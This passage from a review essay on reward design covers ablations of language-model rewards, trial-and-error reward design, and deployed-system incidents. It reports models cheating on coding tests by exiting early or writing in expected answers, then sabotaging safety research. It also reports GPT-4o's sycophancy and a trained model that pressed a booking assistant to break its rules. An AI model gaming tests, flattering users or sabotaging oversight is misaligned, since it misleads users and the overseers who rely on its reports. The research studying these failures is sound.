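The average difference worked well for wrong weights but barely beat guessing for wrong concepts. The range did better on wrong concepts, perhaps because those policies differ sharply from the trusted one but only at a few moments. A third detector, which averaged a different distance measure, scored 45.2 per cent on the epidemic. An auditor would need to know what was wrong with the reward to choose the right detector. The samples are also tiny. The epidemic test has 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies, so its percentages are based on 42 pairs.

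### Taking one term out of a language model's reward

Language-model developers often remove single reward terms to test their effect. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks by calling software tools. Their reward has five terms: valid calls, coverage of the required steps, economy, correct tool names and correct argument values. They retrained the model with each term removed in turn. In a sixth variant, they kept the economy term but changed how many calls it allowed.

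The table shows the change in score on three benchmarks. BFCL tests tool calls over several turns, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and T-Eval tests skills such as planning and retrieval.

| Change to the reward | Weight of the term | BFCL | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid calls removed | 0.5 | −5.2 | +2.1 | −3.4 |
| Coverage removed | 0.5 | −2.4 | +0.4 | −1.5 |
| Economy removed | 0.15 | −4.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
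| Tool names removed | 0.2 | −6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Argument values removed | 0.1 | +1.6 | −4.2 | −0.6 |
| Economy kept, no spare calls allowed | 0.15 | −6.6 | −3.1 | +0.4 |

A term's weight poorly predicts its effect. Removing the tool-name term reduced performance more on every benchmark than removing the coverage term, which has 2.5 times the weight. Whether a term helps also depends on the benchmark. A team that looked only at BFCL would have dropped the argument-value term and lost 4.2 points in customer service.

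The last row shows a small redefinition of the economy term, which penalises calls beyond an allowance. The allowance is normally 1.5 times the number of calls needed, so a task that needs four calls has an allowance of six. The redefinition removes the spare calls, so a model that makes six calls on that task loses about 0.04 points from a maximum reward of 1.3. This change hurt performance more on two of the three benchmarks than deleting the term did, but a reader who checked the list of terms and their weights would not have noticed it.

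When Abdelaziz and colleagues generated the training data with a different model and left the reward unchanged, the BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, and they describe the results of that test as within noise. By that standard, almost every difference in the table could also be noise.

Weights and effects don't match in other ablations either. *SurgQ-VLM* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about surgical videos, using secondary terms with weights of 0.3, 0.05 and −0.3. Removing or replacing any single component lowered accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points. Because the drops are so similar, they might come from some common effect of retraining, which the comparison can't rule out.

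Removing terms from a reward can also make a system look better on the measure that remains. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains a model to rewrite training examples so that another model can learn from them without forgetting other skills. Replacing the full reward with one only for keeping to the task raised the share of rewrites that passed the check from 74.96 to 78.25 per cent, but lowered the second model's score on general skills from 43.17 to 39.23. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains a model to ask useful questions about an image. Without the novelty term in its reward, the model tended to ask generic or redundant questions. *What Broke & Why* reports a search agent that made needless tool calls when its reward had no terms for behaviour.

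*Generation Navigator* (2026) comes close to a pure redefinition. Its agent improves an image over several turns, and designers can measure "image quality" by the best image along the way or by the last one. With a reward for the best image, the agent started from scratch in 65 per cent of its actions. It found a strong image and then produced a worse one, because the reward didn't penalise any decline after the best image. A reward that also covered retention and efficiency led to steady improvement.

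### Three versions of a reward in PROBE

Ablations start from a finished reward, but in *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) also describe the earlier versions of their reward. They trained a small language model to pose as a customer of a flight-booking assistant and provoke the assistant into breaking any of 20 rules, such as getting confirmation before changing a booking. The trained model is a tool for testing the assistant, which did not change.

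The original reward mostly counted rule breaches, weighted by severity. With this reward, the model wrote messages of more than 130 words, confused its role 58 per cent of the time and got stuck in loops 34 per cent of the time. It found breaches of 9 rules. The second version of the reward added terms for reaching deeper stages of a booking, finding less common breaches and sounding like a plausible customer. Role confusion fell to 11 per cent, and the model found breaches of 12 to 14 rules during training.

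The improvement may not be due to the new terms alone, because the team also gave the model a new prompt, introduced 27 customer scenarios and extended each trial from one turn to three. The final version again made several changes at once, reducing the credit for repeated breaches, penalising invented claims more heavily, using scenarios that matched the flight database and stopping conversations that became repetitive.

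Mishra and colleagues varied a few parts of the reward function separately. One change gave half credit for the second breach of the same rule and none after that. One would expect this formula to reduce repeats, but with the GRPO algorithm, recorded breaches rose from 1,090 to 1,914 per 100 conversations, while the share of rules covered stayed at 55 per cent. With DPO, which learns only from the best and worst attempt in each group, the number of breaches hardly changed. Each figure comes from one trained model, so the increase under GRPO may be due to chance.

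Halving the weight on plausibility didn't change which ten rules the model found, and doubling it made the model miss one of them. Redefining success had a larger effect. When the reward gave credit for any breach, rather than separate credit for each rule, the model produced more breaches than any other version but covered 35 per cent of the rules instead of 45. That comparison used a third algorithm, GFlowNet, and also removed other parts of the reward.

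One part of the reward measured the wrong thing even though nobody had edited it. During training, another language model helped judge whether four of the rules had been broken. When two of the researchers labelled 208 cases by hand, they agreed on all but one, but the judge matched their verdict in only 39.6 per cent of cases. The breaches it reported of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302 during GRPO training, and an exact check of the records confirmed none of them. An auditor reading the reward would have seen a sensible rule with a high severity weight, and had to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones to find the fault.

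### The same reward under a different instruction

A change outside the reward function can alter what a system learns from it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models on programming tasks that allowed cheating. The models that learned to cheat also began to behave badly elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated, but the bad behaviour did not spread in the same way.

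In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this effect with the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so the model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by writing in the expected answers. The reward for passing was the same in every condition. The models that learned to pass this way ended up doing so nearly 100 per cent of the time.

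The researchers then tested the models on unrelated scenarios. In one, the model works for a trading firm and can gain influence by framing a colleague for a compliance violation. Models trained with an ordinary prompt became clearly more likely to misbehave. Those whose prompt described the cheating as acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Each condition had five training runs.

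Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this view in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented such cheating as useful to developers. Afterwards, the model approved of cheating in interviews and held to that view when challenged. But after the same reinforcement learning, it misbehaved more than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. An auditor who interviewed the model before reinforcement learning would have predicted that it would misbehave less.

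The evidence for the prompt's benefit is mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tested six prompts on a model with 7 billion parameters. The model learned to cheat under all six, and did so soonest when the prompt encouraged cheating. On two of the tests, misbehaviour was worst with the permissive prompts. This evidence is weak because each prompt had only one run and misbehaviour was already inconsistent across the study's models.

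Narrower experiments suggest that the prompt can tie cheating to the training situation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time when a sentence in the training prompt pointed to a loophole, and almost never once the researchers removed that sentence. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found a related effect without reinforcement learning. After training on only examples of cheating, a model wrote correct programs more often than before under two of four permissive prompts.

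An auditor needs to examine the prompts used in training along with the reward function. Two teams could use the same reward but different training prompts, see the same rate of cheating, and produce models that behave differently in a trading firm.

### Which change looks most dangerous

On this evidence, changing what a term measures looks more dangerous than changing its weight. Wrong concepts failed more often than wrong weights in the simulations, and the average-based detectors were worst at catching them. Removing the spare calls did more harm on two benchmarks than removing the whole term. A plausible explanation is that a new measure can agree with the old one in all ordinary behaviour and diverge only in behaviour that training later produces.

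But the categories overlap. Leaving out political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero. If that case is counted as a misweighting, the score for misweightings in Pan and colleagues' table rises from one in four to two in five, and the score for the category it leaves falls from three in four to two in three. The shooting penalty also changes the goal as well as adding a term, since the accompanying text describes a reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, judged against the game's score.

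The table lists too small a penalty on acceleration as harmless, but in the detector test the researchers labelled 7 of 10 policies from the misweighted merging reward, which appears to be the same one, as problematic. They gave that label to 7 of 23 policies from the average-speed reward. The labels compare policies with one another, so they don't give failure rates, but they make it hard to call the first alteration safe and the second dangerous.

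Added terms look mostly beneficial in the language-model experiments, but this may be largely because researchers publish ablations of the reward they settled on, after discarding terms that didn't help. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a designer adds an untested term. Theory shows that such a term can make endless looping the best policy.

Abdelaziz and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning on the same data. Cloning scored lower in 11 of 12 comparisons, and on the customer-service benchmark it left three of four models worse than before training. These task scores don't show whether either method produced reward hacking.

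A fair comparison of new weights, added terms and redefined features would need one task with a measurable true reward and alterations of comparable size. Researchers could, for example, choose one alteration of each kind so that all three lower the correlation with the true reward by the same amount under ordinary behaviour. They would then train several networks of different sizes on each, with repeated runs. None of these studies matched its alterations in this way, so a small redefinition may have been compared with a large change of weight, or the reverse.

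## Surveys and observation of the people who design rewards

Designers at work usually change whatever seems likely to help, whereas a researcher testing a reward can alter one thing and hold the rest fixed. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Of these, 22 (92 per cent) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error. Seven had found the system exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it. Thirteen had changed the reward because performance had levelled off, and eleven had changed the algorithm or its settings for the same reason.

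Some edits to a reward function close a loophole and so correct which behaviour is rewarded, while others get training past a plateau and may only help one algorithm to learn. The finished formula doesn't show which edits served which purpose.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfit if it performs better than an alternative in the settings where the designer tested it but worse across a wider range of settings. They measured this with a small game called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves for 200 steps around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The goal is to be fed for as many steps as possible.

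A reward in this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The plain goal gives 0 for "hungry and thirsty" and "only hungry", and 1 for "only thirsty" and "neither".

The researchers trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed during training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (the size of each update) and ranked the rewards again. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, two randomly chosen rewards keep their order with probability (1 + τ)/2.

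| Settings compared | τ | Chance that two rewards keep their order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 56% |

One of the most extreme cases was the reward −1, −1, −1, 0.1. Over 1,000 further runs, agents trained with this reward were in the fed state for roughly 6 steps per episode when the discount factor was 0.99 and roughly 47 when it was 0.8.

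The low correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat. With ten agents per reward, chance alone would change the ranking of rewards of similar quality, and the comparison has no baseline from two batches trained with identical settings. A new discount factor also changes the task, so the best policy may differ. At a discount factor of 0.5, a meal nine steps away counts for 0.2 per cent as much as a meal now.

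Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. For 107 rewards written by people, the correlations between four algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The reward −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 produced 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 episodes with one algorithm and 107 fed steps with another. In 30 further runs, the estimates centred on about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still wide but smaller, as expected for a pair that the researchers picked because it was extreme.

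Overfitting complicates ablations of the algorithm. If designers tuned the reward with some component in place, removing that component may hurt performance only because of that tuning. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. An auditor could then judge the first version without needing to know which algorithm the team used.

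### Thirty people and four numbers

The same researchers watched 30 people with some training in reinforcement learning design a reward for the game. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud, and could earn a $10 bonus if their agent finished in the top ten. Every available algorithm could learn from a reward based on the goal alone, but 97 per cent of participants added some guidance. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

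To check the submitted rewards, the researchers computed the best policy for each one directly, using the participant's discount factor, so the results did not depend on a training algorithm. They then compared that policy's score with the score of the best policy for the plain goal. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed, compared with 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

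One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty (reward 1.0), worse to be only hungry (0.3), worse still to be only thirsty (−0.35), and worst to be both (−1.0). Each number looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

The sums show why. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, and earns 0.3 per step. Suppose instead that it sets off for food nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the two grids used, and reaches it before getting thirsty. It spends ten steps only hungry, an average of nine steps with neither complaint, one step only thirsty, and nine steps walking back both hungry and thirsty:

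$$10(0.3) + 9(1.0) + 1(-0.35) + 9(-1.0) = 2.65$$

The trip takes 29 steps, and an agent that stayed at the water for that long would have earned 8.7. Only 39 per cent of trips go this well, because on the rest the agent gets thirsty on the way. Lowering the 0.3 to zero wouldn't repair the reward either. The trip would then total −0.35, compared with 0 for drinking, because the penalty of 1 takes so much off the total during the thirsty walk back. Under the plain goal, the same trip earns 10 and drinking earns nothing.

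The participant had scored each state on its own, without considering how long the agent could stay there or what it would have to pass through to leave. Most participants (83 per cent) showed this habit in their comments, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up. Booth and colleagues consider the habit the main cause of the invalid rewards. Rewarding the agent for not being thirsty also repeats the mistake of treating a means as an end, since water matters in this game only because it lets the agent eat.

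Another participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward function that included one (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0). With food nine steps away, a lucky trip under this reward earns 14.05, slightly less than the 14.5 from drinking. With food three steps away, a lucky trip takes 17 steps and earns 11.35, compared with 8.5 from drinking, so an auditor who tested only this easier layout would have approved the reward.

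Participants also discarded rewards that might have worked better. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had dropped a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant replaced −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1 with −5, 15, 5, 100. With an algorithm called DDQN, the discarded reward gave 138,092 fed steps and the final one gave 1,031. The final reward divided by 100 is −0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1, which is close to the discarded one, so the difference in scale is the likely cause. The count of 15 is probably an overestimate, because with several discarded rewards and three algorithms for each participant, some would beat the final choice by luck.

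The participants were 17 doctoral students, seven undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher, and they worked on a single toy task. Professionals with more than an hour might well do better. But they design rewards with many more than four numbers, and they can rarely check their work against a known goal or an exactly computed best policy.

### Eight checks on published driving rewards

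Specialists with more time also publish rewards with basic faults. Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks and applied them to a sample of 19 publications on driving. They examined ten of these closely, largely by writing to the researchers. In the journal version, failing any of the first five checks indicates a fault, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What the reader looks for | Result for published rewards |
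|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of driving, with no guarantee such as potential-based shaping | 13 of 19 clearly had shaping terms; none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
| Preference order | Two trips that people and the reward rank in opposite orders | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How many successful trips make up for a crash | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
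| Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that the reward omits | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | A reward tuned until the system performed well | All 8 whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete description | No discount factor, end conditions or step length, for example | 9 of 10 |

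The risk check takes only a few lines of arithmetic. In a 2018 reward for crossing an intersection, by Isele and colleagues, the car loses 0.01 at every step of 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, and they let a car that never moves wait out the 20-second limit. Without discounting, the three outcomes are:

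- Successful crossing: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- Crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- Staying put: −100 × 0.01 = −1

The order is right, so this reward passes the preference check. But a success is worth 1.8 more than staying put, and a crash is worth 9.1 less. About five successful crossings (9.1/1.8) make up for one crash, and a car that crashes on one trip in seven scores better than a car that never moves. For it to take 10,000 successes to make up for one crash, the designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 to about 18,000.

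The answer also depends on the time limit, which is not part of the reward. The same study used a limit of 60 seconds where the car's view was blocked. If a successful crossing still took 4 seconds, the car would lose 3 points by staying put, and fewer than two successes would make up for a crash.

Most of the other rewards failed in a simpler way. One gave a point for every metre of progress, so a car that crashed halfway through a one-kilometre trip scored about 501, while a parked car scored 0. Even with a crash penalty of 500, the crashed car would have scored slightly higher. Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving scored higher than staying parked as long as the car crashed less than about once per kilometre.

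These figures depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, but most of the margins are too wide for that to matter. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game. Designers also have a reason to keep crash penalties small, since a system still learning to drive may respond to a huge penalty by never moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping term, or when watching the system changes the designer's understanding of good driving.

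*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* objects that such checks are impractical by hand, using the loophole check as its example, and proposes starting from software that generates critical traffic scenarios automatically. The objection applies less to the risk check, which needs only three trips and some arithmetic, but somebody still has to think of the right trips. In Hungry Thirsty, an auditor could have missed many of the faults by choosing the wrong corners.

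### Rewards written by language models

Language models now do some of this trial and error. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the source code of a robot simulator, and asked it for 16 reward functions written as programs. Their software trained a policy on each reward function and scored the policy with a fixed measure of success. GPT-4 then received the best program and a log of how each reward term had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. Five runs of five rounds each produced 400 candidates per task. The best rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' researchers on 24 of 29 simulated tasks.

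Within each task, all the final rewards were tested with the same algorithm and settings. The settings were chosen to suit the human rewards, which makes the result more impressive, but the comparison didn't test whether the winning rewards would still win with a different algorithm. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a reward's effectiveness depends on the algorithm, and give this as one reason for showing GPT-4 the logs. A search that selects rewards by their results with one algorithm could easily overfit to that algorithm.

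In an example from *Eureka*, GPT-4 altered a constant inside a rotation term, added a penalty for spinning too fast, and weighted all the terms. It also replaced a raw distance with a capped exponential but kept the name "distance_reward". Those edits include scaling, an added term and a redefined feature, so the policy's score alone can't separate their effects.

Later systems search more widely. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges 80 to 512 candidate rewards in a tree and lets the model combine terms from different branches. With GPT-4o, its rewards averaged 2.68 on seven tasks, compared with 2.00 for *Eureka*, on a scale where the human-written rewards score 1. Most of that lead comes from one cabinet-opening task, without which the averages are about 1.34 and 1.19.

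*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises *Eureka* for redundant rounds and the resources needed to evaluate them. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) splits a task into short subtasks, because generating one reward for the whole task tends to be complex and often needs human feedback or extensive search. Other recent systems include *ROOT* (2026) and *MLREF* (2026), which reuses parts of rewards. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this kind of search to rewards for training language models.

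### What search does to the reasons

A person who adds a term can usually say why, even if the reason is bad. When an automated search adds the term, the reason is harder to recover. *Eureka* keeps only the best program from each round and, according to Gao and colleagues, needs to store almost no history. *RF-Agent* stores every candidate's code, score and training log, with a short statement of its design idea. These records take up only megabytes and look like what an auditor would want.

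The model drafts a design idea before writing the code and revises it once the code runs, because bug fixes and the model's own errors can make the code diverge from the idea. The revised statement describes the finished code, not necessarily what the model set out to do. The revision is meant to help the search, and without it scores fell by 4 per cent on a walking robot and 17 per cent on a robot hand.

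Labels inside the code can be wrong as well. In one *RF-Agent* example, two robot hands have to pass an object between them, and the reward contains a term called "smooth_movement_penalty", described in a code comment as encouraging fluid movement. The term measures the distance between the hands, multiplied by 0.01, so hands that move jerkily while close together receive almost no penalty.

The model's next edit turned this term into a "smooth_movement_bonus" for keeping the hands within 0.1 units of each other. When the hands are 0.05 apart, the old term subtracts 0.0005 points and the new one adds about 0.33. The edit made a negligible term substantial, and the new name is as misleading as the old one. Gao and colleagues print both versions but identify a change to a different term as the key one. A change log would record such an edit, but an auditor would still have to read the code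 to notice what it did.

Selecting the best of many candidates also makes a reward harder to audit. If 512 candidates were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, with a normal distribution, the best score would still be about three standard deviations above the average. Gao and colleagues retrain their final rewards with five new random seeds, which gives a fair estimate of how well the winner works but doesn't show which terms made it work. Some terms may have helped, and others may just have been in the program when it won. Telling them apart requires ablations on the winner, which weren't needed for the search.

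## Reports from deployed systems

The only people who can retrain a widely used system with one reward term removed usually work for the company that sells it. Everyone else depends on what the company explains, what its employees leak and what outsiders can measure from the system's outputs. OpenAI has explained two incidents with ChatGPT in some detail. Leaks and published code show that Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) rank posts by weighted sums, which look like reward functions but work differently.

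### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The rollout finished the next day. The updated model flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, staff monitoring early usage and feedback could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

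OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and their relative weights affect the result. The update added a term to this reward, computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had until then limited sycophancy.

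Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. As an invented example, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.4 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 points after any one change and by 0.2 after any two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to reward flattery over frankness. A team would have to train a model for every subset of the changes to find such a combination by experiment, which means eight models for three changes and 1,024 for ten. OpenAI says that its updates often combine many small adjustments.

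OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but none of its release evaluations tracked sycophancy. Its offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model, also looked good. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers haven't improved.

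The only warning came from some expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the favourable numbers despite the testers' impressions. It has since called this the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

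OpenAI's two statements explain the failure differently. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback, and OpenAI promises in it to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The second, from 2 May, attributes the failure to the balance between the signals. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different repairs, because rebalancing short-term signals would not fix a problem caused by the short horizon. Neither statement gives the list of signals, their weights before and after the update, or the size of the increase in sycophancy. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and reports no ablation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the thumbs reward alone would have caused the failure at a higher weight, or whether the memory changes mattered.

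### The goblins

A year later OpenAI traced a much odder habit to a reward, and this time it described the search. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users found the model overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not look alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.4 had made the habit much more noticeable.

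ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities. One of them, Nerdy, accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, so they could have caused this difference without any effect from the reward.

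The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. It scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores, but it doesn't show which feature of the answers raised the score. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, so the higher scores may have been for playfulness rather than for the goblins themselves. The investigators could have tested this by replacing only the word "goblin" in an answer and scoring it again, but OpenAI reports no such test. It also doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference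 in scores. If there were only 21 datasets, for example, 16 of them would make 76.2 per cent, and a reward unaffected by goblins would produce a result at least that high about once in 75 tries.

The training process applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of all mentions of goblins occurred without them. The investigators tracked the words through training and found that mentions without the instructions had grown by nearly the same proportion as mentions with them. For example, if the rate rose from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 with the instructions, it might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without them. An auditor who read the code would have seen that the reward applied to only one personality and could reasonably have concluded that it would affect only that personality.

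The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as training examples. This is behaviour cloning with the model as its own demonstrator. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin", along with "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality as an option, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. It had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction in Codex telling the model to avoid them.

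OpenAI's fix therefore had to cover two of the four design tools. The company removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. If it had removed only the reward, later models could still have learned the habit from the demonstrations.

Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, but this is weaker evidence for the account than it looks. The withdrawal also took the Nerdy instructions out of use, so mentions would have fallen even if the reward had played no part. Ablating the reward would be a stronger test, but OpenAI reports no ablation and has not disclosed the reward's wording or weight. Still, the investigators could use a program to count mentions of goblins, while the GPT-4o team could not detect sycophancy by searching for a single word.

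### Ranking weights and training rewards

A social media feed also works by weighted sums. For each post that a person might see, a learned model predicts how likely that person is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The ranking system multiplies each probability $p_k$ by a weight $w_k$ that people at the company have set, and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. The formula resembles a reward with several terms, each of them a proxy.

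But the model learns only to predict what people will do. The weights are applied to its predictions afterwards, and nothing is trained to maximise this sum. Suppose a reader has a 10 per cent chance of liking post A and a 1 per cent chance of replying to it. For post B, the chances are 2 and 3 per cent. With a weight of 0.5 on likes and 5 on replies, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.16, so B comes first. If an engineer cuts the weight on replies to 1, A scores 0.06 and B scores 0.04, and the order reverses at the next refresh. Anyone with the predictions can work this out on paper. By contrast, when a developer changes the weights in a language model's reward, the model's behaviour doesn't change until it is trained again, and what it then learns may be unexpected.

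Multiplying every weight in a ranking formula by ten does not change the order of the scores, whereas the same change to a reward function can cause training failures in reinforcement learning.

The comparison holds better over months than over a single refresh of the feed. A ranking formula can't create posts, but writers and publishers learn what it favours and write new posts to match. The predictive model then trains on how readers respond to those posts. People thus do part of the searching that a training algorithm does for a policy, so the long-run effect of a weight is about as hard to predict as that of a reward term. Evidence from feeds is therefore mostly about how proxies fail when people adapt to them. It is little help in understanding how a training algorithm can go wrong, as in the spread of goblins from one personality to the rest.

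### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In 2016 Facebook gave users five alternatives to the like: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports, based on internal documents, that from 2017 Facebook's ranking system counted each of these reactions as five likes. The company reasoned that a reaction showed that a post had made more of an impression.

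By the end of that year, people were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes documents from December 2017 in which staff quickly drew up a new metric for the feed, "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg announced it in January 2018 as a way to favour personal connections. *The Wall Street Journal* obtained the points, which *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes:

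| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to how the two people knew each other, for instance as friends or as members of the same group.

Facebook had redefined a feature, because the feed was still supposed to show people what mattered to them but Facebook now measured that differently. To inform the new measure, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, as KEYT reported from the documents. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Facebook used the survey to help set how much each relationship counted, but the points for different types of interaction still varied by a factor of 30.

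The points also did not depend on why someone had reacted. All five emoji carried the same weight, so a violent post that drew many angry faces could get the same boost as a wedding photograph that drew hearts. An article carried by Canal Meio describes this problem. Comments had a similar weakness, because a quarrel produces comments faster than agreement does. Fifty significant comments earned 1,500 points before multipliers, the same as 1,500 likes.

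Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, noticed this from outside Facebook within the year. He emailed the company about a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with one another about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching an audience. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which reported the email, noted that BuzzFeed had a vested interest because it had built its business on posts that spread on Facebook. One publisher's experience also isn't enough to separate the effect of the new points from changes in its own output or in the news.

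A Facebook employee wrote in an internal document that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague agreed this was possible. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to a passage from the *Washington Post* article reproduced by beSpacific. An outside report from the same year, described by Nieman Lab (2021), found that the new ranking had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that angry reactions dominated many pages.

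Facebook eventually reduced the weight of the angry reaction from five likes to zero. Engagement did not change, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a short summary of the *Post*'s findings. This is the closest thing to an ablation in the Facebook case, and it suggests that removing the weight did not worsen anything the company was measuring. The weight could still have mattered, because a change in which posts people see can leave the total number of likes and comments the same, and the harm that the data scientists had found was in the content of the posts.

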